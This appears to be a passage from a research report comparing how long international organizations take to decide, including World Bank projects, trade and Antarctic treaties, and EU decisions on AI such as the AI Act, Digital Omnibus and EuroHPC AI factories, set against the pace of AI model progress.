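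The World Bank mostly finances longer-term projects. Kilby (2013), in *The political economy of project preparation*, found that it too prepared projects substantially faster for countries that mattered geopolitically, especially to the United States. The Bank doesn't publish when it first identified a project, so Kilby inferred the timing from project identification numbers, a method that Kilby (2011) explains.

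According to Devpolicy's *The political economy of project preparation* (2013), a summary of the research, project preparation was up to 25 percent, or 126 days, shorter for countries that voted with the United States on important matters in the General Assembly. It was up to 18 percent shorter for countries with an elected seat on the Security Council. The first figure implies that preparation normally takes about 500 days.

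Faster preparation seems to make World Bank projects less successful. In *Assessing the impact of World Bank preparation on project outcomes*, Kilby (2015) found that projects with longer preparation were significantly more likely to receive a satisfactory rating. Difficult projects may need more preparation and also fail more often, which would distort a simple comparison, so Kilby used only the differences in preparation time that political factors could explain. This works if a country's political importance affects the result only through preparation time. If the Bank also approves weaker projects for its favored borrowers, some of the apparent harm from faster preparation comes from the choice of projects.

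## Comparisons across organizations: decisions per year and the length of treaty talks

Studies of wars, peace operations and emergency loans measure time from such different starting events that nobody can use them to rank organizations by speed. To compare many organizations at once, researchers have mostly counted the decisions each adopts in a year. Others have timed treaty negotiations, which have a beginning and an end no matter who takes part.

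### Which organizations adopt more decisions

*Decision-Making in International Organizations* (Sommerer and Tallberg, 2016) counts the decisions that 20 organizations made each year between 1980 and 2015. It includes only decisions by the main body in which governments sit, such as the Council in the EU. The EU adopted about 800 acts a year in the 1980s, while the International Whaling Commission adopts about a dozen a year and the Arab Maghreb Union adopted ten in its entire existence.

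Sommerer and Tallberg tested whether the number of members, their disagreements and the voting rule explain how many decisions an organization adopts in a year. They measured agreement indirectly, by how similarly the members vote in the UN General Assembly, as Binder and Golub did for the Security Council. Organizations adopted fewer decisions when they had more members and when those members voted less alike. The following percentages, calculated from the published coefficients, show how both effects depended on the voting rule.

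| Change | Output under majority voting | Output under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| ten more members | −12% | +14% (could be chance) |
| voting similarity rises by 0.1 | +8% (could be chance) | +37% |

The result for disagreement is what bargaining theory predicts, but the result for membership is the opposite of what Sommerer and Tallberg expected. They suggest that a large organization has trouble assembling a winning majority. That doesn't explain why extra members would do less harm under unanimity, which requires an even larger coalition. With only 20 organizations, a few unusual ones could produce this pattern.

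The effect of the voting rule by itself is unclear. Unanimity is associated with nine times as many decisions when the model gives each organization its own baseline, and with less than half as many when it doesn't. Neither number is a usable estimate, because Sommerer and Tallberg had no data on how voting rules changed over time, and a model can't separate the effect of an unchanging rule from an organization's other permanent differences. The results in the table are more reliable because membership and voting similarity change from year to year.

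Output was also more likely to drop sharply in the years after new members joined, especially two years after. Toshkov's counts for the EU after 2004 show no such general drop.

### Measuring growth instead of totals

In *Decision-making in international organizations*, Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021) extended the research to 30 organizations from 1980 to 2011. They changed the measure to compare each organization's output with its own past, because the difference between the EU's total and the Whaling Commission's mostly reflects how much each is responsible for. One index compares a year with the three years before it, and the other compares it with the average of all earlier years. Both use logarithms, and a score of 1 means no change.

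The two indices can diverge, as they did after the Organization of African Unity became the African Union in 2002. The organization's output grew for several years and then leveled off at a higher rate, so the short-term index returned to normal while the long-term index kept rising.

In the main models, organizations that made more use of majority voting scored higher on the long-term index. Moving from 0.12 to 0.37 on a scale of how far governments have given up their individual vetoes (from the lowest quarter of the sample to the highest) raised the index by 0.14. For comparison, the EU's index rose by 0.04 between 2010 and 2011, which corresponds to about 120 additional decisions. The effect was not statistically significant without the controls for individual years or without those for individual organizations.

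Neither membership size nor divided preferences had a detectable effect in these models, although their effects were among the clearest results from 2016. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, since one explains the level of output and the other its growth. But both effects disappeared when the measure and sample changed, so they are a weak basis for predictions.

Sommerer and colleagues focused mainly on how rules combine. Giving outside groups such as charities, companies and scientists more access raised the long-term index by 0.24 where majority voting was most common, but lowered it by 0.17 where governments kept their vetoes. The proposed reason is that outsiders bring information and ideas, which a single government can discard if it has a veto. Contrary to expectations, giving more authority to independent secretariats and courts was associated with lower output on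 average, possibly because governments have to spend time supervising these bodies.

### Why output isn't speed

An organization can adopt many decisions and still be slow. Suppose organization A receives 100 proposals a year and takes five years over each. After the first five years, it adopts 100 decisions a year and has 500 proposals pending. Organization B receives ten proposals a year and takes two months over each. It adopts ten decisions a year and rarely has more than two proposals pending. A adopts ten times as many decisions as B but takes 30 times as long over each.

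Becoming faster doesn't permanently raise output either. If A cuts its time from five years to four, its pending proposals fall from 500 to 400. A adopts 100 extra decisions while the queue shrinks, then returns to 100 a year because it still receives only 100 proposals a year. A lasting rise in output requires more proposals or fewer failures. Majority voting could cause either, for example by encouraging governments to propose things that one opponent would previously have stopped. The long-term scores could therefore be higher without any change in speed.

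Counting decisions also gives a routine renewal the same weight as a major treaty. Sommerer and colleagues recognize that an organization might adopt fewer decisions because it puts more into each one. They consider this less common than real deadlock, and cite the UN Security Council, whose output rose in the 1990s as the great powers used their vetoes less.

### How long trade talks take

Trade negotiations come closer to a measure of speed because each has a start and an end. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, searched news reports for the dates of 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. Such agreements lower barriers only among the countries that sign them. Talks took an average of 28 months from the announcement that they would begin to the announcement of a deal, which often came weeks or months before the signing ceremony.

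Talks between more countries took longer. In the Cox model, doubling the number of parties reduced the chance of a deal at any given moment by 36 percent, with an uncertainty range of 24 to 46 percent. With ten countries instead of two, the chance was 64 percent lower. The chance of a deal was also about half as high when the countries came from different regions of the world. Richer countries and those that traded more finished sooner, but how much the partners already exported to each other made no detectable difference.

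Governments signed all 88 agreements, so the sample excludes talks that collapsed or were still under way. If talks among large groups fail more often, the number of governments affects the chance of a deal even more than estimated.

Moser and Rose studied regional trade agreements because the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its predecessor have held only nine worldwide rounds of talks, too few for a statistical analysis.

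| Round | Start | Participants | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 23 | 6 |
| Annecy | 1949 | 13 | 4 |
| Torquay | 1950 | 38 | 7 |
| Geneva II | 1955 | 26 | 16 |
| Dillon | 1960 | 26 | 22 |
| Kennedy | 1964 | 62 | 37 |
| Tokyo | 1973 | 102 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 123 | 91 |
| Doha | 2001 | 153 | unfinished after 123 |

The later rounds had more participants and took much longer, but they also had wider agendas. The early ones were mostly about tariffs, while the Uruguay round also covered services and intellectual property. The table also shows that more participants did not always mean longer talks, since Torquay had more participants than either of the next two rounds and took less than half as long.

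WTO members never concluded the Doha round as a whole, but they have settled parts of it separately. A list by the think tank PPI (2022) includes a 2013 agreement on customs procedures and a 2022 agreement on fishing subsidies. Negotiators finished the fishing agreement in a 48-hour session, more than 20 years after the round began.

### What the talks are about

The number of issues is harder to study than the number of countries because it requires reading the agreements. Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, did this for 198 trade agreements since 1990, measuring how many provisions in each went beyond what the same countries had accepted in earlier agreements. The median time to signature was about 645 days, or 21 months.

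Democracies concluded trade talks faster than autocracies, possibly because their leaders want to show results before an election. But they became reluctant when an agreement went beyond their previous commitments on about 19 percent or more of its provisions. The most difficult areas were services, investment, intellectual property and product standards. Voters can't easily tell how an agreement in these areas will affect them, so governments ask for exceptions, which take time to negotiate. In the final hours of the North American Free Trade Agreement talks in the early 1990s, for example, Canada was still insisting on a right to screen large foreign investments.

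Lechner and Wüthrich also modeled which countries start negotiating. Pairs whose earlier agreements were similar were more likely to begin. Pairs that want very different things therefore tend to be missing from the data, which can make it look as if disagreement doesn't slow talks. Different starting positions had no effect on the length of talks in the 2016 draft but made them longer in a later version of the analysis, so the effect evidently depends on how one builds the model.

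Moser and Rose found no detectable difference in length between talks that covered services and talks that covered only goods. Their test was crude because it treated one additional chapter the same as ten. Mölders (2016), in *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, found that talks took longer when agreements included additional provisions, when there were more than two parties, and when the parties faced stronger political constraints at home. On balance, the evidence suggests that a wider agenda lengthens talks, mainly when the agenda is new to the countries involved.

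There is less research on other kinds of treaties. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, introduced a dataset of 170 negotiations because there was hardly any systematic evidence on how such talks proceed. In a later analysis of 168 agreements, Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, found that when an international organization made the first proposal, talks on security took longer and talks on other subjects were shorter. Perhaps governments welcome a prepared draft on subjects such as fisheries but want to control the text on security. Or organizations may step in on security mainly when governments have already failed to agree.

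Setting an expiry date seems to shorten negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff, 2015) found that, in a random sample of agreements on many subjects, those without a fixed end took twice as long to negotiate as short-term ones. This fits the EU's crisis laws, where the fastest measures were temporary or narrow. However, governments may also choose short terms for subjects that were already easy to agree on, so adding an expiry date to a contested treaty might save much less than half the time.

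### Antarctica, where every party can block

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set the continent aside for peace and science. Its members make further rules by consensus at regular meetings. In *Decisions at the end of the world*, Van Elteren (2026) traced what happened to 1,595 working papers submitted to these meetings from the early 1990s to 2025.

| Outcome at the meeting that received the paper | Papers | Share |
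|---|---|---|
| adopted as a numbered decision | 522 | 33% |
| agreed without a numbered decision | 425 | 27% |
| referred or postponed | 286 | 18% |
| noted | 193 | 12% |
| not agreed | 41 | 3% |
| mixed, unclear, withdrawn or not found | 128 | 8% |

A third is a respectable share for a body in which every member has a veto. The share rises to 59 percent if it includes papers that members agreed on informally, which a count of formal decisions would miss. In 2014, for instance, a committee accepted Australia's checklist for cleaning up old sites and added it to a manual.

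But the shares aren't true success rates. A paper can contain several recommendations, and members may adopt only some of them. Language models did much of the reading and sorting, without an independent human check. We also don't know how many of the 286 postponed papers succeeded at a later meeting. The 3 percent that members explicitly failed to agree on is also a poor measure of how often the veto matters, because governments may not submit proposals they expect someone to block.

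At the 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, China, with Russia's support, blocked special protection for the emperor penguin, although an overwhelming majority was in favor. At the same meeting, the members agreed on two new protected areas.

Van Elteren also examined how often the members revisit existing rules. The treaty's environmental protocol requires them to start reviewing each protected area's management plan at least every five years. Of 84 site rules adopted between 1995 and 2012, 54 percent were first changed or replaced after exactly five years and another 12 percent after six. Only eight were untouched after twelve years, compared with two-thirds of the meetings' internal decisions and 79 percent of their non-binding resolutions from the same period.

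The five-year clustering is good evidence that the review clause sets the timing, but weaker evidence that such a clause would make members revise any kind of rule. Site plans concern specific places and rarely touch on national interests, so members might have updated many of them anyway. A review clause also can't force agreement when a member objects.

Rules can also take years to take effect after they are adopted. In 2005 the members adopted rules on who pays for environmental damage in Antarctica, and two decades later these had still not entered into force.

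The Antarctic record also shows that the number of decisions can be a misleading measure. The meetings adopted about 11 numbered decisions a year in the late 1990s and 23 a year in 2020–2025, but much of this growth came from maintaining earlier decisions. Since 2005, two-thirds of new decisions have amended, replaced or retired an older one, compared with a fifth in the preceding decade. On a growth index like the one Sommerer and colleagues used, the increase would still look like a large improvement.

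### What the measures have in common

The trade studies provide the best evidence that additional participants slow decisions down. The output studies are split on this. The Antarctic data can't be used to test it, because they follow a single forum and don't compare larger memberships with smaller ones.

The treaty studies also suggest that content affects speed. Democracies conclude trade deals faster when the deals stay close to their earlier commitments, and treaties with an expiry date take less time to negotiate. The Antarctic study found that 90 percent of the binding rules adopted since 2005 changed, replaced or retired an earlier one, though it doesn't measure how quickly rules pass. Counts of decisions leave out what each decision contains, so they can't show whether content affects speed. An organization can also have a high count while making no progress on its hardest problem,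 as happened at the Antarctic meeting in Hiroshima.

These figures can't be compared directly. Regional trade talks took 28 months on average and EU co-decision laws about 20, but the EU figure is counted from when the Commission presents a complete draft, whereas trade negotiators usually start without a common text. Adoption rates also cover different lengths of time. By the end of 1996, the Council had adopted 80 percent of the directives proposed in 1974–95, which had between one and 22 years to pass. The 33 percent rate for Antarctic papers counts only those adopted at a single meeting.

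## How long the EU and other bodies have taken over AI decisions

The EU took 1,149 days to pass its general law on AI and 231 days to pass the law that postponed important parts of it. In between, it twice decided to give its joint supercomputing program a new task, and those decisions took 145 and 185 days. All four decisions have official dates, so their durations can be compared with those in the statistical studies.

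The AI Act governs how AI is deployed. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets duties for "high-risk" ones, such as sorting job applications. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act. The other two decisions concern compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Both amended the regulation on the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy and run supercomputers. One added "AI factories", which are supercomputers with support services for companies and researchers. The other added "AI gigafactories", which are to have more than 100,000 advanced chips each, compared with 25,000 in the largest AI factory.

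| | AI Act | Digital Omnibus on AI | AI factories | AI gigafactories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 21 April 2021 | 19 November 2025 | 24 January 2024 | 15 July 2025 |
| Governments agree among themselves | 6 December 2022 | 13 March 2026 | 23 May 2024 | late November 2025 |
| Parliament's position | 14 June 2023 | 26 March 2026 | opinion only | opinion only |
| Deal between Parliament and Council | 9 December 2023 | 7 May 2026 | – | – |
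| Signature or adoption | 13 June 2024 | 8 July 2026 | 17 June 2024 | 16 January 2026 |
| **Duration in days** | **1,149** | **231** | **145** | **185** |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 | 9 July 2024 | 20 January 2026 |
| First practical effect | first bans, 2 February 2025 | duties postponed, 27 July 2026 | call for sites, 10 September 2024 | call for bids, 30 July 2026 |
| Days from proposal to first effect | 1,383 | 250 | 230 | 380 |
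| Procedure | co-decision | co-decision | consultation | consultation |
| Voting rule | QMV | QMV | QMV | QMV |

The durations end at signature for the co-decision laws and at adoption for the Council's own regulations. Most of the dates for the AI Act and the Omnibus come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The Omnibus's signature date comes from EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and its entry into force from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The dates for the AI factories come from EuroHPC JU (2024), except the date of the governments' agreement in May, which comes from IEU Monitoring (2024).

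### Where the AI Act's time went

Parliament and the Council spent most of the AI Act's 1,149 days working out their own positions. The Council needed 594 days and Parliament 784. Their negotiators then reached a deal in 178 days, and the final votes, legal checks and translation took another 187.

Parliament started slowly because several committees wanted to take charge of the law. It took until December 2021 to decide that the committees for the internal market and for civil liberties would lead jointly. Their two rapporteurs presented a draft in April 2022, a year after the proposal. According to the European Commission, other members responded with more than 3,000 amendments, and five further committees contributed opinions.

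Trilogues took place in June, July, September, October and December 2023, and the last one took three days. Parliament approved the result in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. The European election was less than three months away, so the law was one of the old files that Parliament and the Council hurried to finish before it.

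### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by what they were for. This works for software that ranks job applicants, but the proposal had no rules for models with no single purpose, such as those that can write essays, translate and program.

The Council added provisions on general-purpose AI to its position of 6 December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, but national officials had been discussing the subject since late 2021, so the provisions can't have been a response to ChatGPT. Parliament went further in June 2023, after half a year of public excitement about ChatGPT. It wanted separate sets of duties for general-purpose systems, for the large "foundation" models they are built on, and for models that generate text or images.

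By then the governments had become more divided. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. The final text still sets duties for all general-purpose models, with exceptions for free and open-source ones. It sets stricter duties for models with "high-impact capabilities" that could pose a systemic risk. A model falls into this stricter group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, unless its provider can show otherwise.

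Parliament adopted its position 190 days after the Council did, and the deal took another 178 days. The total of 368 days is a rough upper limit on the delay caused by the late addition of general-purpose models. Even without those days, the process would have taken 781 days, longer than the 639-day average for co-decision laws. Some of the Council's earlier work also concerned these models, which would add to the delay. But the negotiators had many other disputes to settle, above all over facial recognition by the police, so the actual delay was probably well below 368 days.

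The figure of 1,149 days is misleading for the rules on general-purpose models, because the proposal didn't cover them. The Council's position was the first official one to include them, and the law was signed 555 days later, a bit less than the average law takes. The rules applied from August 2025, but the Commission could fine companies for breaking them only from August 2026, more than three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT.

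A statistical study would miss all of this. Hurka and Haag, for example, measured only the Commission's original proposals. The AI Act's proposal had 89 recitals and the adopted law has 180, so a study like theirs would treat the Act as half its final length and leave out its most disputed chapter.

### The Digital Omnibus: a law with a deadline

Most of the AI Act's rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By 2025 it was clear that the technical standards companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules would not be ready in time. The Commission therefore proposed postponing those rules through the Digital Omnibus. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026) describes adoption before 2 August as a priority, and the Omnibus entered into force six days before that date.

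It delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside products, such as lifts and toys, by a year, to 2 August 2028. The AI Act's main duties will therefore start to apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the law in April 2021.

Parliament didn't use its urgent procedure for the Omnibus. Two committees prepared it together, and Parliament received opinions from three other committees, the European Central Bank and two advisory bodies, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). In the same seven months, the negotiators made real changes to the text, such as restoring a duty to register systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission had presented the Omnibus together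 with a proposal on other digital laws, but Parliament and the Council handled the Omnibus separately, so it didn't have to wait for the other proposal.

They also added a ban, which wasn't in the proposal, on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent ("nudification") or child sexual abuse material. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban to a scandal around the start of 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, spread large numbers of such images online. The ban became law about half a year later and has applied since 2 December 2026.

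Like the rules on general-purpose models, the ban skipped the slow first stages that a separate proposal would have had to go through, because a suitable law was already under negotiation. But this route depends on luck. The scandal came a few weeks after the Commission had opened the AI Act for amendment, and a year earlier there would have been no such law to attach the ban to.

The final vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. On the AI Act, 49 members abstained, so unusually broad support doesn't explain the speed.

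### Compute: quick laws and slow machines

In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced the plan that became the AI factories. The Commission made a formal proposal 133 days later, and the Council then took slightly longer than that to adopt it.

The decision on AI gigafactories followed a similar course, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). National officials began work nine days after the proposal, six weeks before the Council formally consulted Parliament. In six meetings they rewrote the purchasing rules, allowed a gigafactory to spread over several countries, and tightened the conditions for companies from outside the program. A qualified majority would have been enough, but as usual the governments kept negotiating until none objected, which was after the sixth meeting.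 The Council adopted the regulation on 16 January 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Creation of artificial intelligence gigafactories officially approved by EU Council* (2026).

The decision on AI gigafactories took 40 days longer than the one on AI factories. The summer break is enough to explain the difference. It fell between the officials' first two meetings on gigafactories, which were 39 days apart as a result, while the negotiations on AI factories ran from January to June. Gigafactories are also a bigger commitment, at an estimated €3–5 billion each.

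Choosing the sites for the AI factories was also fairly quick. EuroHPC JU invited applications in September 2024, with a first deadline of 4 November (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Launches AI Factories Calls to Boost European Leadership*, 2024). The first seven sites were public by 10 December (Silicon Republic, *EU selects seven locations for AI factories in Europe*, 2024), 321 days after the Commission proposed the law. Two more rounds, in March and October 2025, brought the total to 19 (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

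Getting the machines running has taken much longer than passing the law. In December 2024, the plan was to have the first factories working by 2026. Finland was among the first seven countries chosen, but its supercomputer was still only on order at the end of August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*). That was 950 days after the Commission proposed the law, which the Council had passed within 145 days. Greece inaugurated its machine, DAEDALUS, in October 2026 (EuroHPC JU, 2026), 22 months after its site was selected. But work on DAEDALUS had begun before the selection, so 22 months underestimates how long a new machine takes.

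The gigafactories fell behind schedule even earlier. According to the European Commission's *EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe's AI and quantum capabilities* (2026), the Commission planned in January 2026 to open the call for bids by the end of March. The call opened on 30 July, 191 days after the regulation took effect, so preparing it took slightly longer than passing the law. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gave 12 November as the deadline and early 2027 as the expected date for choosing up to seven projects. Each project should start operating within 18 months.

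That schedule has slipped too. In November the deadline for one of the call's two categories moved to 4 February 2027 because some governments hadn't completed their national budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Even without further delays, the first gigafactories are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028, three years after the proposal. Although QMV made the regulation easier to pass, any government can still hold up most of the public money, because it is to come from the EU's next seven-year budget, which the member states have to adopt unanimously.

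Another law on compute is at an early stage. Sheil reports that on 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a cloud and AI development act, which would have member states designate zones where data centers would get permits faster.

### AI decisions outside the EU

The starting points for timing decisions outside the EU are less uniform.

| Decision | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
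| Council of Europe's AI convention | negotiators first meet, April 2022 | adoption, 17 May 2024 | 25 months | two-thirds majority |
| UN scientific panel on AI | governments agree to create it, 22 September 2024 | resolution on its terms, 26 August 2025 | 11 months | majority |
| Autonomous weapons | governments agree to hold talks, November 2013 | decision to start developing rules, 21 November 2026 | 13 years | consensus |

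The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 countries and isn't part of the EU. Its AI convention commits the countries that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. The talks took 25 months, close to the 28-month average that Moser and Rose found for regional trade talks, even though more than 50 governments took part. One reason may be that the convention requires less, since it largely exempts national security and lets each country choose how to deal with private companies. The 25 months also exclude the preparation by another committee, which studied the need for a treaty from 2019 to 2021.

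The UN panel has 40 experts who assess research on AI but can't tell any government what to do. Governments promised to create it in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, and then took 11 months to agree on how it would work. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over the objections of the United States, which could have stopped the panel if the decision had required consensus.

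The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, work by consensus under a treaty on conventional weapons. Governments met informally from 2014, set up a formal expert group that first met in 2017, and agreed on a list of guiding principles in 2019. On 21 November 2026 they decided to start developing rules. The experts have two years to draft them, and governments have not settled whether the rules will be binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

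A study that timed the drafting of these rules would start counting in November 2026 and miss the 13 years before it. Similarly, the longest delay in the Security Council's handling of a civil war often comes before the war reaches its agenda. The consensus rule in Geneva doesn't fully explain the delay over autonomous weapons, because a majority there couldn't have forced the major military powers to join a treaty. The General Assembly, which decides by majority, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, but the resolution mainly asked for a report, which is much easier to agree to than restrictions on one's own weapons.

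### Comparison with the statistical findings

The AI Act's slow passage is consistent with the studies. Kaveshnikov and Domanov found that directives covering new ground took longer, and Hurka and Haag found the same for large proposals. The AI Act was both new and large, while the three faster decisions amended existing laws.

Parliament had the same powers over the AI Act and the Omnibus, and qualified majority voting applied to both, so neither factor can explain why the AI Act took five times as long. The AI Act was more novel, longer and less urgent, and it imposed duties, whereas the Omnibus mostly delayed them. Two laws are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

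Parliament's role fits the findings less closely. The two Council regulations on EuroHPC took 165 days on average, and the Omnibus took 231, or 40 percent longer. That is well below the increases of 114 percent that Drüner estimated for co-decision and at least 140 percent that Häge found for farm laws. The August deadline may have offset part of the delay that Parliament would normally cause. The EuroHPC regulations are also an odd comparison group because they distribute money and machines, which governments tend to like, and formally count as non-legislative acts, which Häge left out of his data.

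The Omnibus illustrates the effect of urgency. It passed in less than eight months, faster than almost all co-decision laws. If Parliament and the Council had missed the deadline, the high-risk duties that the Omnibus was meant to delay would have started to apply, so the deadline was more than a political promise. Like the main measures of the fastest crisis laws, the main measure of the Omnibus was also narrow and temporary.

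The effect of pressure from national leaders is harder to see in these cases. In November 2024 they called for a "simplification revolution", and EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* presents the Omnibus as part of the Commission's response. But leaders had also asked the Commission for a clear definition of high-risk AI systems in October 2020, and the AI Act still took more than three years.

These cases can illustrate the models but are too few to test them. In Bressanelli and colleagues' data, a tenth of all adopted co-decision laws took more than three years. If AI laws were no different from other laws, the chance that at least one of two would take that long is 19 percent, so the AI Act's duration doesn't show that the EU is unusually slow to legislate on AI.

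The table of EU decisions also includes only proposals that were adopted. It therefore leaves out a directive that the Commission proposed in September 2022 to make it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

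## What the measured times imply for decisions on AI compute and deployment

A law that the Commission proposed on 7 March 2025 would be adopted on 6 December 2026 if it took the average 639 days. In that time, AI models went from failing a test of abstract reasoning to solving nearly all of it. In the test, ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The test includes only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). On 14 May 2025 the best models, including OpenAI's o3, scored 3 percent, and the researchers treat anything below 5 percent as noise. On 17 November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test.

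Somewhat faster lawmaking would also have been too slow. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 89.2 percent by 9 June 2026, when the average law would still have needed 180 days.

Many laws take much longer than the average. Bressanelli and colleagues found that 17.7 percent of co-decision proposals were still pending after 30 months, a point that would fall in September 2027 in this example. The true share is probably slightly higher, because their total includes some pending proposals that were less than 30 months old when the data ended.

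### How fast models change

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the fourth, released on 18 November, as offering frontier-level performance at a lower cost. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that it scored only one point more than the company's previous best model on a general index. Counting releases therefore exaggerates how often capabilities change in a way that matters for a law.

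According to a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reported in Sina's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026), American and Chinese developers have taken 44 days on average between new models since April 2026, a third of the earlier interval. OpenAI's four main models from GPT-5.6 in July to GPT-6.2 in November are also 44 days apart on average, based on the dates in ARC Prize's results. At this pace, a developer would release about 15 models while an average law was pending, compared with about five at the earlier pace.

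Models can go from low to near-perfect scores on a benchmark within a few of these intervals. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test, puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules they have to discover. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent on it in July 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in early September with the standard test setup and 99.9 percent with another.

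A third measure of pace is the gap between closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No authority can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a score to when the weights of an open model with the same score came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

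The gap also depends on the skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at 4.4 months for the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap for cyber capabilities.

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| EU gas-savings measure | 16 |
| Average time between new models since April 2026 | 44 |
| Open-weight gap when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out | 64 |
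| EU regulation on AI factories | 145 |
| Open-weight gap in cyber capabilities | about 180–210 |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | 231 |
| Average co-decision law | 639 |
| AI Act | 1,149 |

Benchmarks can overstate how much AI progress a law has to catch up with. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need. At a success rate of 80 percent, estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Most deployment rules concern ordinary use, for which the companies' internal data are the better guide. For hacking, though, one success in several attempts may be enough to do harm, so a standard of 80 percent would understate the danger.

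### Rules for deployment

Co-decision laws are the natural comparison for EU rules on deployment, but a major AI law differs from the average one. Bressanelli and colleagues' model for the years since the Lisbon Treaty gives a rough idea of how much these differences affect how long a law takes.

| Feature of the proposal | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| on the Commission's yearly list of priorities | 0.52 |
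| twice as many recitals | 0.71 |
| expands the EU's powers | 0.82 |
| new law instead of an amendment | 1.16 |
| response to a crisis | 1.92 |

(The figure for recitals follows from their coefficient of 0.61, assuming that they used natural logarithms.)

The first four ratios multiply to 0.35. By the time half of a group of ordinary amendments had been decided, 78 percent of proposals with these four features would still be pending. If the Commission also presented the proposals as a response to a crisis, they would still be slower than ordinary amendments, with 63 percent pending at that point.

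This calculation is rough because it assumes that the features don't influence each other's effects, and several of the ratios change as a proposal gets older. The Commission probably puts contested laws on its list because they need a push, so taking a law off the list wouldn't speed it up. But the result suggests that 639 days is too optimistic for a new, long and ambitious AI law. The Omnibus is a better comparison for a limited amendment with a hard deadline.

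For rules that also bind countries outside the EU, the closest measured times are 25 months for the Council of Europe's AI convention and an average of 28 months for regional trade talks. Neither includes ratification, so the rules would take longer than that to bind anyone.

### Paying for compute and choosing sites

Council approval is a small part of the time it takes to build a compute cluster. The Council took 185 days to approve the AI gigafactories, but the first ones are unlikely to open until about three years after the proposal. Halving the Council's time would bring the opening forward by three months, less than a tenth of the full wait.

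Project preparation is a better comparison for choosing sites and signing contracts. The World Bank seems to take about 500 days to prepare a project. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) gives a figure of one to two years for projects of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The overview is part of a series on whether governments should jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

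A joint AGI project might take longer to agree on a site than the EU did. Governments compete to host a cluster because it stands in one country while the others help pay for it. The EU eased this problem by spreading its AI factories and gigafactories over many sites. A project that needed all its chips in one place couldn't satisfy as many governments, and would have to compensate those that lost some other way.

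ITER, an experimental fusion reactor with seven members, resembles such a project more closely. According to Forethought, the EU holds about 46 percent of the votes and each of the other six members about 9 percent. But the budget, changes in cost sharing and the admission of new members require unanimity, so the weighted votes don't apply to the questions on which a joint compute project would most likely stall. None of the statistical studies covers ITER, so they can't show how much time its unanimity rule adds.

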